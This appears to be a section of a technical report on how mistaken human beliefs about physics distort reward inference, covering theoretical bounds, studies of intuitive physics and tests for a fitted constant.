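The theorem starts from the difference between predicted and real choices. To apply it to mistaken physics, an analyst also needs to know how much a false belief about the dynamics changes a person's choices. Hong and colleagues give a corollary for this:

$$D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward for a single step and $\gamma$ the discount factor. $\Delta_P$ is the largest error in the transition probabilities for any state and action, where the error is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the person expects and the real ones. If a person believes that their moves slip 10% of the time and the real figure is 30%, the error is 0.2 for the intended square plus 0.2 for the others, or 0.4.

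With four actions, $R_{\max}$ = 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, the factor in front of $\Delta_P$ is 2 × 4 × 1/0.01 = 800. By the corollary, $D$ is therefore at most 320 for the person who underestimates slipping.

This is true but useless, because $D$ can't get anywhere near 320. (The following calculation is this report's own.) If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, a person can gain at most 10 units over the whole discounted future, so no action can look more than 10 units better than another. A soft-optimal person therefore takes even the worst of the four actions at least about once in 66,000 choices, which caps $D$ at 11.1. The corollary improves on this cap only when $\Delta_P$ is below 0.014, which requires the person to know the chance of slipping to within 0.7 percentage points.

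The factor $|A|$ is unnecessary because $D$ is an average over actions, weighted by how often the person takes each one, and so can't exceed its largest term. Dropping the factor reduces 800 to 200. The $(1-\gamma)^2$ is harder to avoid in a general theorem because it allows for the worst case, in which the false belief affects every step and each mistake spoils everything that follows. By contrast, a person in an open part of the grid who misjudges the chance of slipping loses almost nothing.

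### Physics without chance

For most of the constants in the earlier examples, the corollary has a more serious problem than slack, because $\Delta_P$ can be as large for a tiny error as for a big one. When physics is deterministic, each action leads to exactly one next state, and the person expects exactly one too. Suppose they believe that gravity is 9.82 m/s² instead of 9.81. After one second of falling, they expect an object to be 5 mm below where it really is. They give probability 1 to a state whose real probability is 0, and probability 0 to the state that occurs, so $\Delta_P$ is 2, its largest possible value. It would also be 2 if they believed that gravity was twice as strong as it is.

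The corollary's limit on $D$ is far above any value $D$ could take, whether the misestimate is negligible or absurd. It therefore doesn't support the claim that a slightly wrong value of gravity leads to a slightly wrong inference.

That claim may still be true, because the problem is how the corollary measures error. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compare ways of measuring the difference between two predictions. One of them, total variation, is half the sum that $\Delta_P$ uses. They point out that it reaches its maximum whenever two predictions don't overlap, however close together they are. They prefer the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance one would have to move the first set of outcomes to turn it into the second. For the falling object, this distance is 5 mm.

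This distance gives a more useful bound if the value function is smooth. (The bound is original, but it uses the same reasoning as published ones.) Suppose that moving the state by a distance $x$ never changes its value by more than $Lx$, that the person never mispredicts the next state by more than $w$, and that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. Each misprediction then changes the apparent value of an action by at most $\gamma L w$. The changes add up over later steps to at most $\gamma L w/(1-\gamma)$, and so

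$$D \le \frac{2\gamma L w}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ = 0.9, the value changes by at most 10 units per metre, and the misprediction is 1 mm per step, then $D$ is at most 0.18. Halving the misprediction halves this limit. Asadi and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed course of action, and *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves one for deterministic systems.

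All of these bounds require smoothness. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) stresses that this assumption is indispensable, since a small error in the state can cause a large error in a value that jumps. Landing a spacecraft involves such a jump. The lander in the earlier example falls at 4 m/s, and firing its engine slows it by 2 m/s every second. Suppose the game counts any touchdown faster than 0.5 m/s as a crash. A player who fires at a height of 3.94 m lands safely, and one who fires at 3.93 m crashes. Near that height, $L$ is effectively infinite, so even this bound is uninformative for players who fire there.

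### Rewards that hide behind a false belief

Skalse and Abate prove that if the reward can be anything, then any error in the assumed dynamics, however small, can make the observer infer a reward that has almost nothing to do with the real one. The result holds for all the common models of human choice, including the soft-optimal policy.

Suppose a move takes a person to the left square 51% of the time and to the right square 49% of the time, but they believe the odds are even. They would gain a million points on the left and lose a million on the right, so they expect these to cancel and treat the move as worth nothing. At the real odds, it is worth 20,000 points on average. An observer who assumes the person knows those odds would expect them to want the move if they cared about the squares. Because they show no interest in it, the observer concludes that neither square matters to them.

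The example depends on a reward whose parts cancel exactly under the false belief. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an analyst might avoid the theorem's conclusion by ruling out such rewards, as long as the real reward isn't ruled out too. The puck task does this by assuming that the person wants the puck to stop at a single target, which excludes a reward of a million points on one spot and minus a million on the next.

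They also object that Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward as the distance between two lists of numbers. Doubling every reward counts as a large error on this measure, even though it doesn't change which plans are better. The measure also treats a very small reward and its exact opposite as close, although they rank all plans in reverse order. This matters for a reward with a separate number for each square of a grid. It matters much less when the goal is the position of a landing pad, because the distance between the real and inferred positions is the error an analyst would care about.

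An error in the assumed amount of noise is harmless by comparison. Skalse and Abate cite their earlier proof that an observer who is wrong only about the rationality constant $\beta$ still infers a reward that ranks all plans correctly.

### Testing the claim on landers and grids

Little about deterministic physics follows from the theory, so the case for small distortions depends on experiments by Hong and colleagues. They began with simulated people in grid worlds that had five actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and moves that slipped 30% of the time. The simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping. The researchers varied how far these beliefs were from what the observer assumed, to compare the error in the predicted choices with the error in the inferred reward.

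The corollary applies to these grids because they involve chance, but the limit it gives is even looser than before. If $R_{\max}$ is 1, the factor is 25,000. A person who believes that moves never slip has a $\Delta_P$ of 0.6, which gives a limit of 15,000 on a quantity that can't exceed about 51.

Their other simulations used Lunar Lander, with a pilot who misjudged the engine's power. The game's physics was deterministic, so $\Delta_P$ was at its maximum for every wrong value of thrust. In both kinds of simulation, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the observer's model came closer to predicting the person's choices, as the encouraging theorem implies. None of the simulated people behaved like the adversarial cases in the discouraging theorem.

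This is good evidence that ordinary misestimates aren't adversarial, at least in tasks like these. A pilot who misjudges the engine brakes too early or too late on every approach, and no landing pad other than the pilot's real target explains all of those approaches well. The result may not hold for tasks with rare disasters, like the short cut along the cliff.

Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people, who tended to fly the lander without allowing enough for gravity. Nobody knows exactly how these people's choices depended on their goals, so the researchers couldn't adjust a false belief as they had in the simulations. Instead, they trained a model to imitate the recorded play and blended it in different proportions with an optimal policy. The blend set the observer's assumption about how people fly, which ranged from perfectly to as the recordings suggest. The observer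 inferred people's goals more accurately as the share of the imitation model increased.

So a model that is only partly right about real people can still be partly right about what they want. But the blends don't represent people whose beliefs about physics are slightly wrong. For the puck, an equal blend of someone who believes friction is 0.2 and someone who believes it is 0.3 sends half the pucks about 2 m and half about 3 m, while a person who believes friction is 0.25 sends them all about 2.5 m. The average distance is the same, but the patterns of error are very different.

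The blends also follow a single path from perfect play to real play. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if an analyst's mistaken theory of human error were just as far from the truth in another direction. It also doesn't show that misjudged gravity caused the players' errors. As in the assistance study on the same game, slow reactions could have caused them, and a model that imitates people copies those too.

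### Calling it noise

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning treat human error as random, which is simpler but works badly when the error is systematic. In the ten puck launches described earlier, a person with a 2 m target chose 3.43 m/s eight times and the speeds on either side once each. Suppose an observer knows that the target is at either 2 m or 3 m and considers both equally likely. If the observer assumes that the person knows the real friction and chooses with the usual amount of noise, the launches are $e^{50}$ times as probable for a 3 m target as for a 2 m one, so the observer becomes almost certain of the wrong target.

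Assuming more noise only slows the convergence on the wrong target. With a $\beta$ of one tenth, the launches still favour that target by about 150 to 1, and another ten launches would raise the odds to about 22,000 to 1.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with many kinds of bias in small random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They scored observers by how much probability each gave to the real reward. Observers who knew the person's bias did well, but those who assumed plain noise would have scored better by ignoring the person's behaviour and giving all 64 rewards equal probability. Assuming noise also made inference much worse in a simulated driving task with short-sighted drivers.

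One of their biases, the *illusion of control*, resembles the underestimated slipping in the grid worlds. They model it by raising each transition probability to a power $n$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a move goes as intended 80% of the time and to each side 10% of the time, an agent with this bias and $n$ = 2 believes it goes as intended 97% of the time.

In many cases, observers who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount still did much better than those who assumed noise. Similarly, in the puck example, an analyst who realises that the person overestimates friction, but puts their belief at 0.28 instead of 0.30, infers a target at 2.14 m, which is far closer to the true target than 3 m. However, Chan and colleagues studied only simulated people, each with one bias specified in advance. With a real person, choosing the right kind of bias may be the hardest part.

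### Feedback from people who have the world wrong

So far, the observer has learned from what people do. Many AI systems learn instead from people's opinions of the system's behaviour, and a person who has the physics wrong may approve of the wrong behaviour. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, most of them students at Arizona State University.

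Participants helped plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. The researchers randomly told each participant either that the ground was stable and walking along the edge of a hole was completely safe, or that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants never saw Elfie move, so they couldn't find out whether what they had been told was true.

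They then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes, and gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between pairs of routes, dragging points on a planned route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to replan. The researchers scored each person's feedback by how closely the resulting routes matched the best ones for slippery ground rather than stable ground. About half the participants saw pictures of dry grass and the rest saw pictures of ice, and the researchers analysed the two groups separately. The effects in the table are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

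| Effect | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in perceived risk from the "stable" message | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Change in feedback for each standard deviation of perceived risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the message on feedback through perceived risk | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| Effect of the message on feedback by other routes | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The message changed what people believed about the ground, and people who thought it more dangerous preferred routes that kept away from the holes. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't solve the problem. They also conclude that the effect is the same on grass and ice, but the evidence is weak because the interval for the difference, −0.64 to 0.10, includes substantial differences.

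On grass, perceived risk accounts for a little over half of the message's total effect, but on ice it accounts for only a third. Some of the rest may also come from beliefs, because a single rating on a five-point scale can't capture everything a person thinks about slippery ground. But the messages may also have changed what people wanted. The "slippery" message began with "BE CAREFUL!" and the "stable" one with "Relax", and a person who reads the first may care more about avoiding a fall without thinking a fall is more likely. The researchers tried to avoid this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, but messages without those opening words would have been a cleaner test.

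The trial didn't feed anyone's answers to a learning algorithm, so it doesn't measure how wrong the inferred rewards would be. A rough calculation suggests that they could be very wrong. In the version of the task that the researchers used to work out the best routes, each step loses 1 point, falling into a hole loses 100, and anyone crossing a slippery tile beside a hole has a one-in-three chance of falling in. Suppose that crossing one such tile saves four steps. A person who believes that the ground is stable approves of the short cut. An algorithm that assumes they know about the slipping would infer that they see a fall as a penalty of less than 12 points, and it may then take risks that they would not accept.

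The opposite mistake is safer but harder to correct. If a person wrongly fears a safe shortcut, the algorithm infers that they prefer long routes. Shaheen and colleagues point out that watching the robot might not help, because a cautious person may never let it take the shortcut, and so never see that nothing goes wrong.

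## When is a mistaken constant the wrong explanation of an error?

An analyst can fit a friction coefficient to anyone's puck launches, whatever made the pucks miss. If a mistaken belief about friction wasn't the cause, the fitted coefficient may still describe those launches well, but it will mispredict the person's errors in another task, at another distance or later in the session. Several rival explanations have experimental support, and each makes at least one prediction that a wrong constant doesn't.

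### Drawing a path and catching the ball

Someone who misjudges gravity should misjudge it whenever they predict a fall. Smith, Battaglia and Vul tested this in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains* by giving students three tasks about a ball that flies off a pendulum when its cord is cut. In the first, students saw where the cord would be cut and moved a bucket to catch the ball. In the second, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. In the third, they drew the ball's path on four paper diagrams of the pendulum.

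The analysis covers 32 students. Each faced 48 different catches and 48 matching releases, five times apiece, and couldn't see the ball fall. They found out only whether it had landed in the bucket, and the researchers found no evidence that the students learned from this.

The researchers compared each student's catches and releases with a Newtonian model and with four cruder rules, such as one in which the ball always drops straight down. The Newtonian model was the best fit for 24 of the 32 students. But only seven students drew roughly Newtonian paths, and half of the 24 drew the ball leaving in a straight line at an angle. Of the eight students whom a cruder rule fitted best, two drew roughly correct paths and none drew the path that their rule implied.

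Some students in a follow-up experiment drew a ball released at the bottom of its swing as dropping straight down, although it is moving sideways at its fastest there. Fitting a gravity value to such drawings would give nonsensical results. A ball released at 2.3 m/s, for example, travels about 1.04 m sideways while falling 1 m. For it to travel only 10 cm sideways, gravity would have to be more than 100 times its actual strength, and for it to fall perfectly vertically, gravity would have to be infinite.

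The follow-up tested whether people draw the wrong path because a diagram doesn't move. Sixty-seven students drew paths on a screen, about half of them after watching the pendulum swing. Watching changed their ideas about how fast the ball was moving when the cord was cut, but it didn't improve their physics. When the cord was cut at the top of the swing, where the ball is momentarily still and so drops straight down, 24% of those who saw a still picture drew the right path, compared with 6% of those who had watched the motion.

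Smith and colleagues suggest that people simulate the motion when they need a precise answer, and otherwise sketch an answer from simple rules they could put into words. The researchers haven't tested this directly. They also consider whether drawings are a noisier expression of the same knowledge, but think this less likely because people describe similar wrong paths in words without drawing anything. Tiredness might have contributed to the errors in the drawings in the main experiment, where the drawings always came last.

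None of this rules out a wrong constant in the catching task. A flat screen doesn't show how far away the pendulum is, so the researchers left the strength of gravity as an adjustable number in their Newtonian model. That model could still have been the best fit for a student who had the wrong value. But the results count against measuring a constant in one kind of task and using it in another. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reports that the belief that heavy objects fall faster affects how people imagine a fall and which falls look natural to them, but doesn't seem to affect how they catch.

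### Rules of thumb for pouring

People may also switch methods within a single task. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, asked students how far a cup must tilt before marbles fall out of it. The 54 combinations varied in the shape of the cup, the shape and size of the marbles, and whether the cup was full or half full. Each student saw a still picture of an upright cup and answered with a slider from 0° to 135°. The analysis included 42 students.

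The students overestimated the angle by 7.8° on average when the correct angle was small and underestimated it by 9.9° when it was large. The error changed direction at about 65°. A mistaken belief about friction can't explain both errors. The simulated marbles had no friction, so the students could only have assumed too much of it, and that should have made them overestimate how far every cup has to tilt.

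Li and colleagues propose that people imagine the cup tilting at a steady speed, with some random error in where they imagine the marbles. If this would take too long, they use a formula instead, which adds up contributions from the size and shape of the marbles, the shape of the cup and how full it is. The researchers got the weights in this formula from the correct angles, not from the students' answers. They then compared the combined model with its two parts:

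| Model | Correlation with students' answers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 0.77 | 17.5° |
| Formula only | 0.73 | 12.1° |
| Simulation up to 68.2°, formula beyond | 0.83 | 10.0° |

The combined model fits best, but it has more adjustable parameters than either of the models it combines. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted it to the complete data set, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would predict new cups.

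The comparison also leaves out a simpler explanation. Students who weren't sure may have drifted towards the middle of the slider, which would make them overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones without changing their method. The middle was 67.5°, almost exactly where the errors changed direction. Repeating the experiment with a slider that runs to 180° would help test this. If the point where the errors change direction moved towards 90°, the scale would be the likely cause, but if it stayed near 65°, the switching account would look much stronger.

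An analyst who saw only the cups that pour early would find a consistent overestimate and could easily attribute it, wrongly, to a belief in friction. That explanation would not account for the cups that pour late.

### Is there a physics engine in the head?

The pendulum and pouring studies both assume that people sometimes mentally run something like a physics engine, the software that simulates how objects move in a video game. In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (2021), Davis, Marcus and colleagues argue that such simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about the physical world.

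They argue that a physics engine needs a complete description of the starting situation, while people often manage with very little information. Suppose an airline loses a locked suitcase, which turns up three days later in the wrong city, battered but still locked. The owner can infer that the shirt they packed is still inside, using only the rule that things stay inside closed containers. The owner couldn't simulate the journey, because nobody knows what happened to the suitcase.

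People make systematic mistakes about which way a loaded balance beam will tip. Davis and colleagues say that simulation doesn't explain these mistakes and that imperfect perception of the beam can't account for them. A wrong value of gravity can't either, because changing gravity multiplies the turning effect on both sides by the same factor and so never changes which side goes down.

Other objections concern what any simulation would have to do. In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues identify three commitments essential to simulation theories. As Davis and colleagues describe them, a simulation has to keep track of every object, move all parts of the scene forward at the same rate, and give answers that obey the laws of probability. In experiments, people often failed to notice when one or two objects appeared or disappeared, and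 sometimes let one part of a scene run ahead of another. They also judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake known as the *conjunction fallacy*.

No false belief about physics can produce the conjunction fallacy by itself, because under any internal dynamics, the probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. This holds whether the false belief is a single friction coefficient or a table with 9,604 entries.

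Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, reply that people do simulate, but sometimes leave things out. In their experiment, a cannonball flies towards a pink ball that is falling near a hole in some grass. When the question is how likely the pink ball is to land on the grass, it doesn't mention the cannonball, so a person may forget to include it. Let $h$ be the chance that the cannonball hits, $a$ the chance that the pink ball lands on grass after a hit, $b$ the chance that it does so without one, and $S$ the chance that the person includes the cannonball. The average answer is then

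$$p(\text{grass}) = S\,[\,h a + (1-h)\,b\,] + (1-S)\,b.$$

Suppose $h$ = 0.8, $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.1. Someone who always includes the cannonball gives a landing on grass a probability of 0.74, which is correctly higher than the 0.72 for a hit *and* a landing on grass. If people include the cannonball only 87% of the time, their average answer for a landing on grass falls to 0.66. The question about both events mentions the cannonball, so that answer stays at 0.72, and people commit the fallacy of rating both events together as more likely than one of them alone.

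The value of 87% best fitted the answers of 60 participants to 15 scenes. The model's predicted differences between the two answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the real differences. The researchers adjusted only $S$, because they took $h$, $a$ and $b$ from participants' own ratings. The model also explains why the fallacy appears in some scenes but not others. Over all 15 scenes, participants correctly rated the joint event as less likely, by 5.9 percentage points on average. In the four scenes most like those of the original experiments, they rated it 9.0 points *more* likely.

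This answers one objection well. But participants also committed the fallacy in some scenes where the model predicts little or none, and the researchers tested only one kind of scene, while the original experiments also found the fallacy with block towers and bouncing balls. The reply doesn't address the suitcase or the balance beam. Davis and colleagues also complain that simulation theories make no general predictions until someone says in advance which problems people simulate. That seems right, and anyone who claims that a person has a constant wrong should likewise say beforehand which tasks the mistake will affect.

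When people leave an object out of their reasoning, they can also appear to be wrong about its properties. An analyst who fitted the cannonball's mass to people's answers about the grass would conclude that they think the cannonball is too light to push the pink ball far. Mentioning the cannonball in the question should correct the error if people had overlooked it, but not if they had misjudged its mass.

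### Knowing the physics but planning without it

Davis and colleagues retell a story by the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, a regular scuba diver. She swam out to a boat to fetch weight belts for herself and two friends, put on her own, took one in each hand, and slipped into the water. She sank to the bottom of the harbour and nearly drowned. She had carried lead belts for years and knew that her own was weighted to leave her only just buoyant. An analyst could describe her behaviour with a belt mass close to zero, but she didn't believe the belts were that light; she had left the weight of the extra ones out of her plan.

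Reddy and colleagues raised the same possibility for people who control machines. Suppose the first 2 m of the puck's table is smooth, with a friction coefficient of 0.2, and the rest is covered in felt, with a coefficient of 0.4. The target is at 3 m, which needs a launch of 3.96 m/s. A person in a hurry plans as though the whole table were smooth and launches at 3.43 m/s, so the puck stops at 2.5 m. They already know that the coefficient of felt is 0.4, so if someone tells them, they may well launch at the same speed again.

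Internal-to-real transfer can still help this person, because it depends on the physics they plan with and not on what they would say if asked. When they request 3.43 m/s, the device infers that they want the puck to travel 3 m and launches it at 3.96 m/s. But if the person takes the time to plan properly, they request 3.96 m/s, which is already the correct speed. The device then infers a target of 4 m, launches at 4.85 m/s, and sends the puck a metre too far. A false belief usually changes only when the person gets new information, but a simplified plan can disappear as soon as they have more time or more at stake. A device that corrects for a simplified plan would need to detect that change within a single attempt.

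Teaching is also a poor remedy, because the person's belief is already right. Exaggerating the effect of the felt might remind the person to think about it, but a line on the table or a display that shows where the puck will stop would do that without making the machine behave worse.

Giving a person more time to plan is also a simple way to find out which kind of error they are making. If their misses shrink even though they have learned nothing new, they probably had the right physics already. Someone who believes that felt is as slippery as the bare table would keep missing.

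### Beliefs that change during the session

A mistaken constant can be the right kind of explanation even if its value changes as the person learns. Suppose a person starts out believing that the friction coefficient is 0.4 when it is really 0.2, and each slide they watch halves the remaining error. Over ten launches, their average believed friction is 0.24. An analyst who fits one constant to all ten would predict that the next puck will overshoot by 20%, but it will overshoot by only 0.1%. The fitted value is too low for the first three launches and too high for the other seven.

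This pattern is easy to find if the analyst keeps the trials in order. The early and late launches give different coefficients when fitted separately, and the errors left over from a single fit drift from one side to the other. The students in the study by Neupärtl and colleagues settled within about six trials, so an analyst may have to look closely at the first few trials. Steady performance doesn't prove that a person has found the right constant, because people can also improve by changing tactics, as they may have done when they punched balls that fell at constant speed.

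### Putting a fitted constant to the test

An analyst can check a fitted constant in three steps:

1. Fit it on some tasks and use it to predict others.
2. Change the real physics and see whether the errors shift as the constant predicts.
3. Compare how well it predicts new actions with how well noise alone or slow reactions would.

Suppose a person launches pucks by holding down a button, and the launch speed is proportional to how long they press. The real friction coefficient is 0.2. With targets at 0.8, 1 and 1.2 m, the pucks go about 50% too far, and an analyst fits a model to these misses and estimates that the person believes the coefficient is 0.30. At least four explanations could account for roughly these misses. The person may really believe that the coefficient is 0.30. Or they may know the real value but let go of the button slightly late, which adds 0.45 m/s to every launch,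 deliberately aim half a metre past the target, or use a rule of thumb that doubles the speed when the distance doubles.

| Cause of the misses | Stop for a 0.8 m target | Stop for a 1.2 m target | Fitted friction | Predicted stop for a 3 m target | Real stop for a 3 m target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes friction is 0.30 | 1.20 m | 1.80 m | 0.30 | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| Lets go late | 1.25 m | 1.74 m | 0.30 | 4.5 m | 3.8 m |
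| Aims half a metre too far | 1.30 m | 1.70 m | 0.30 | 4.5 m | 3.5 m |
| Doubles speed for double distance | 0.96 m | 2.16 m | 0.32 | 4.7 m | 13.5 m |

If launch speeds vary by 10%, stopping points vary by about 20%, or roughly 30 cm for the near targets. A few launches at short range therefore can't distinguish the false belief from the late release or the deliberate overshoot. At 3 m, the average of ten launches has a standard error of less than 30 cm, which is usually small enough to rule out a prediction of 4.5 m when the true average is 3.8 m. The rule of thumb's prediction is so far off at 3 m that a single launch would be enough to rule it out.

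We can't use distance to tell apart every pair of causes. Someone who overestimates gravity by 50% would match the first row exactly, and on a slope, someone who misjudges both the friction and the angle would match it almost exactly. The test shows that some constant is wrong without showing which one.

Real data show similar signs when the assumed form is wrong. When Neupärtl and colleagues compared the square-root and proportional rules on students who could see their pucks slide, the errors left over from the proportional rule had a correlation of −0.69 with distance, compared with 0.10 for the square-root rule. Most students also looked less steady under the proportional rule, because its systematic errors were counted as unsteadiness. An analyst should therefore suspect the assumed form when leftover errors trend with distance or a person seems unusually erratic.

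The second step has to suit the task. Changing the friction to 0.30 reveals nothing new if people launch the puck without seeing where it goes, because they will press for just as long on either surface. The person with the false belief should then be accurate at every distance, while the puck of the person who lets go late would hit the target at 1 m but stop about 45 cm short at 3 m. Both results can be predicted from how long each person pressed at those distances before the change.

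It's more useful to change the launcher and tell the person. Suppose the button gives twice as much speed for the same press, and the person plans presses half as long to compensate. Someone who believes friction is 0.30 still sends the puck 1.5 m when the target is at 1 m. But for someone who releases the button late, the same delay now adds 0.89 m/s, and the puck goes 2.1 m.

In a task with continuous control, changing the constant can help distinguish a false belief about it from slow reactions. In the earlier lander example, a slow player and a player who underestimates gravity both fired the engine at 3 m when the lander was falling at 4 m/s. An analyst could lower the game's gravity to the fitted 0.93 m/s² without telling the players, which would make 3 m the right height at that speed, and both would land safely. At 8 m/s, the right height would be 12 m, and the player with the false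 belief would fire there. The slow player would fire at about 14 m, and the lander would stop 2 m above the ground. The analyst would have to finish the test within a few attempts, before either player learned the new gravity.

In the last step, the analyst fits each model to one set of actions and then calculates how probable it makes a different set. Suppose the person does believe that friction is 0.30, and each model has been fitted only to launches at near targets. The person then makes ten new launches at a 3 m target, with an average speed of 4.20 m/s and the usual 10% variation. The false-belief model typically makes these launches about 37 times as probable as the late-release model does, and about 1,600 times as probable as a noise model, in which the person knows the friction and the errors are only random. The noise model can account for the short-range misses only if launch speeds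 vary by 26%, so it spreads its predictions over many speeds that the person never uses.

Testing on new launches matters because a flexible model can fit old ones even when its explanation is wrong. If the analyst had included the 3 m launches in the fit, a longer delay and somewhat more noise could have let the late-release model partly account for them, and the gap between the explanations would have narrowed.
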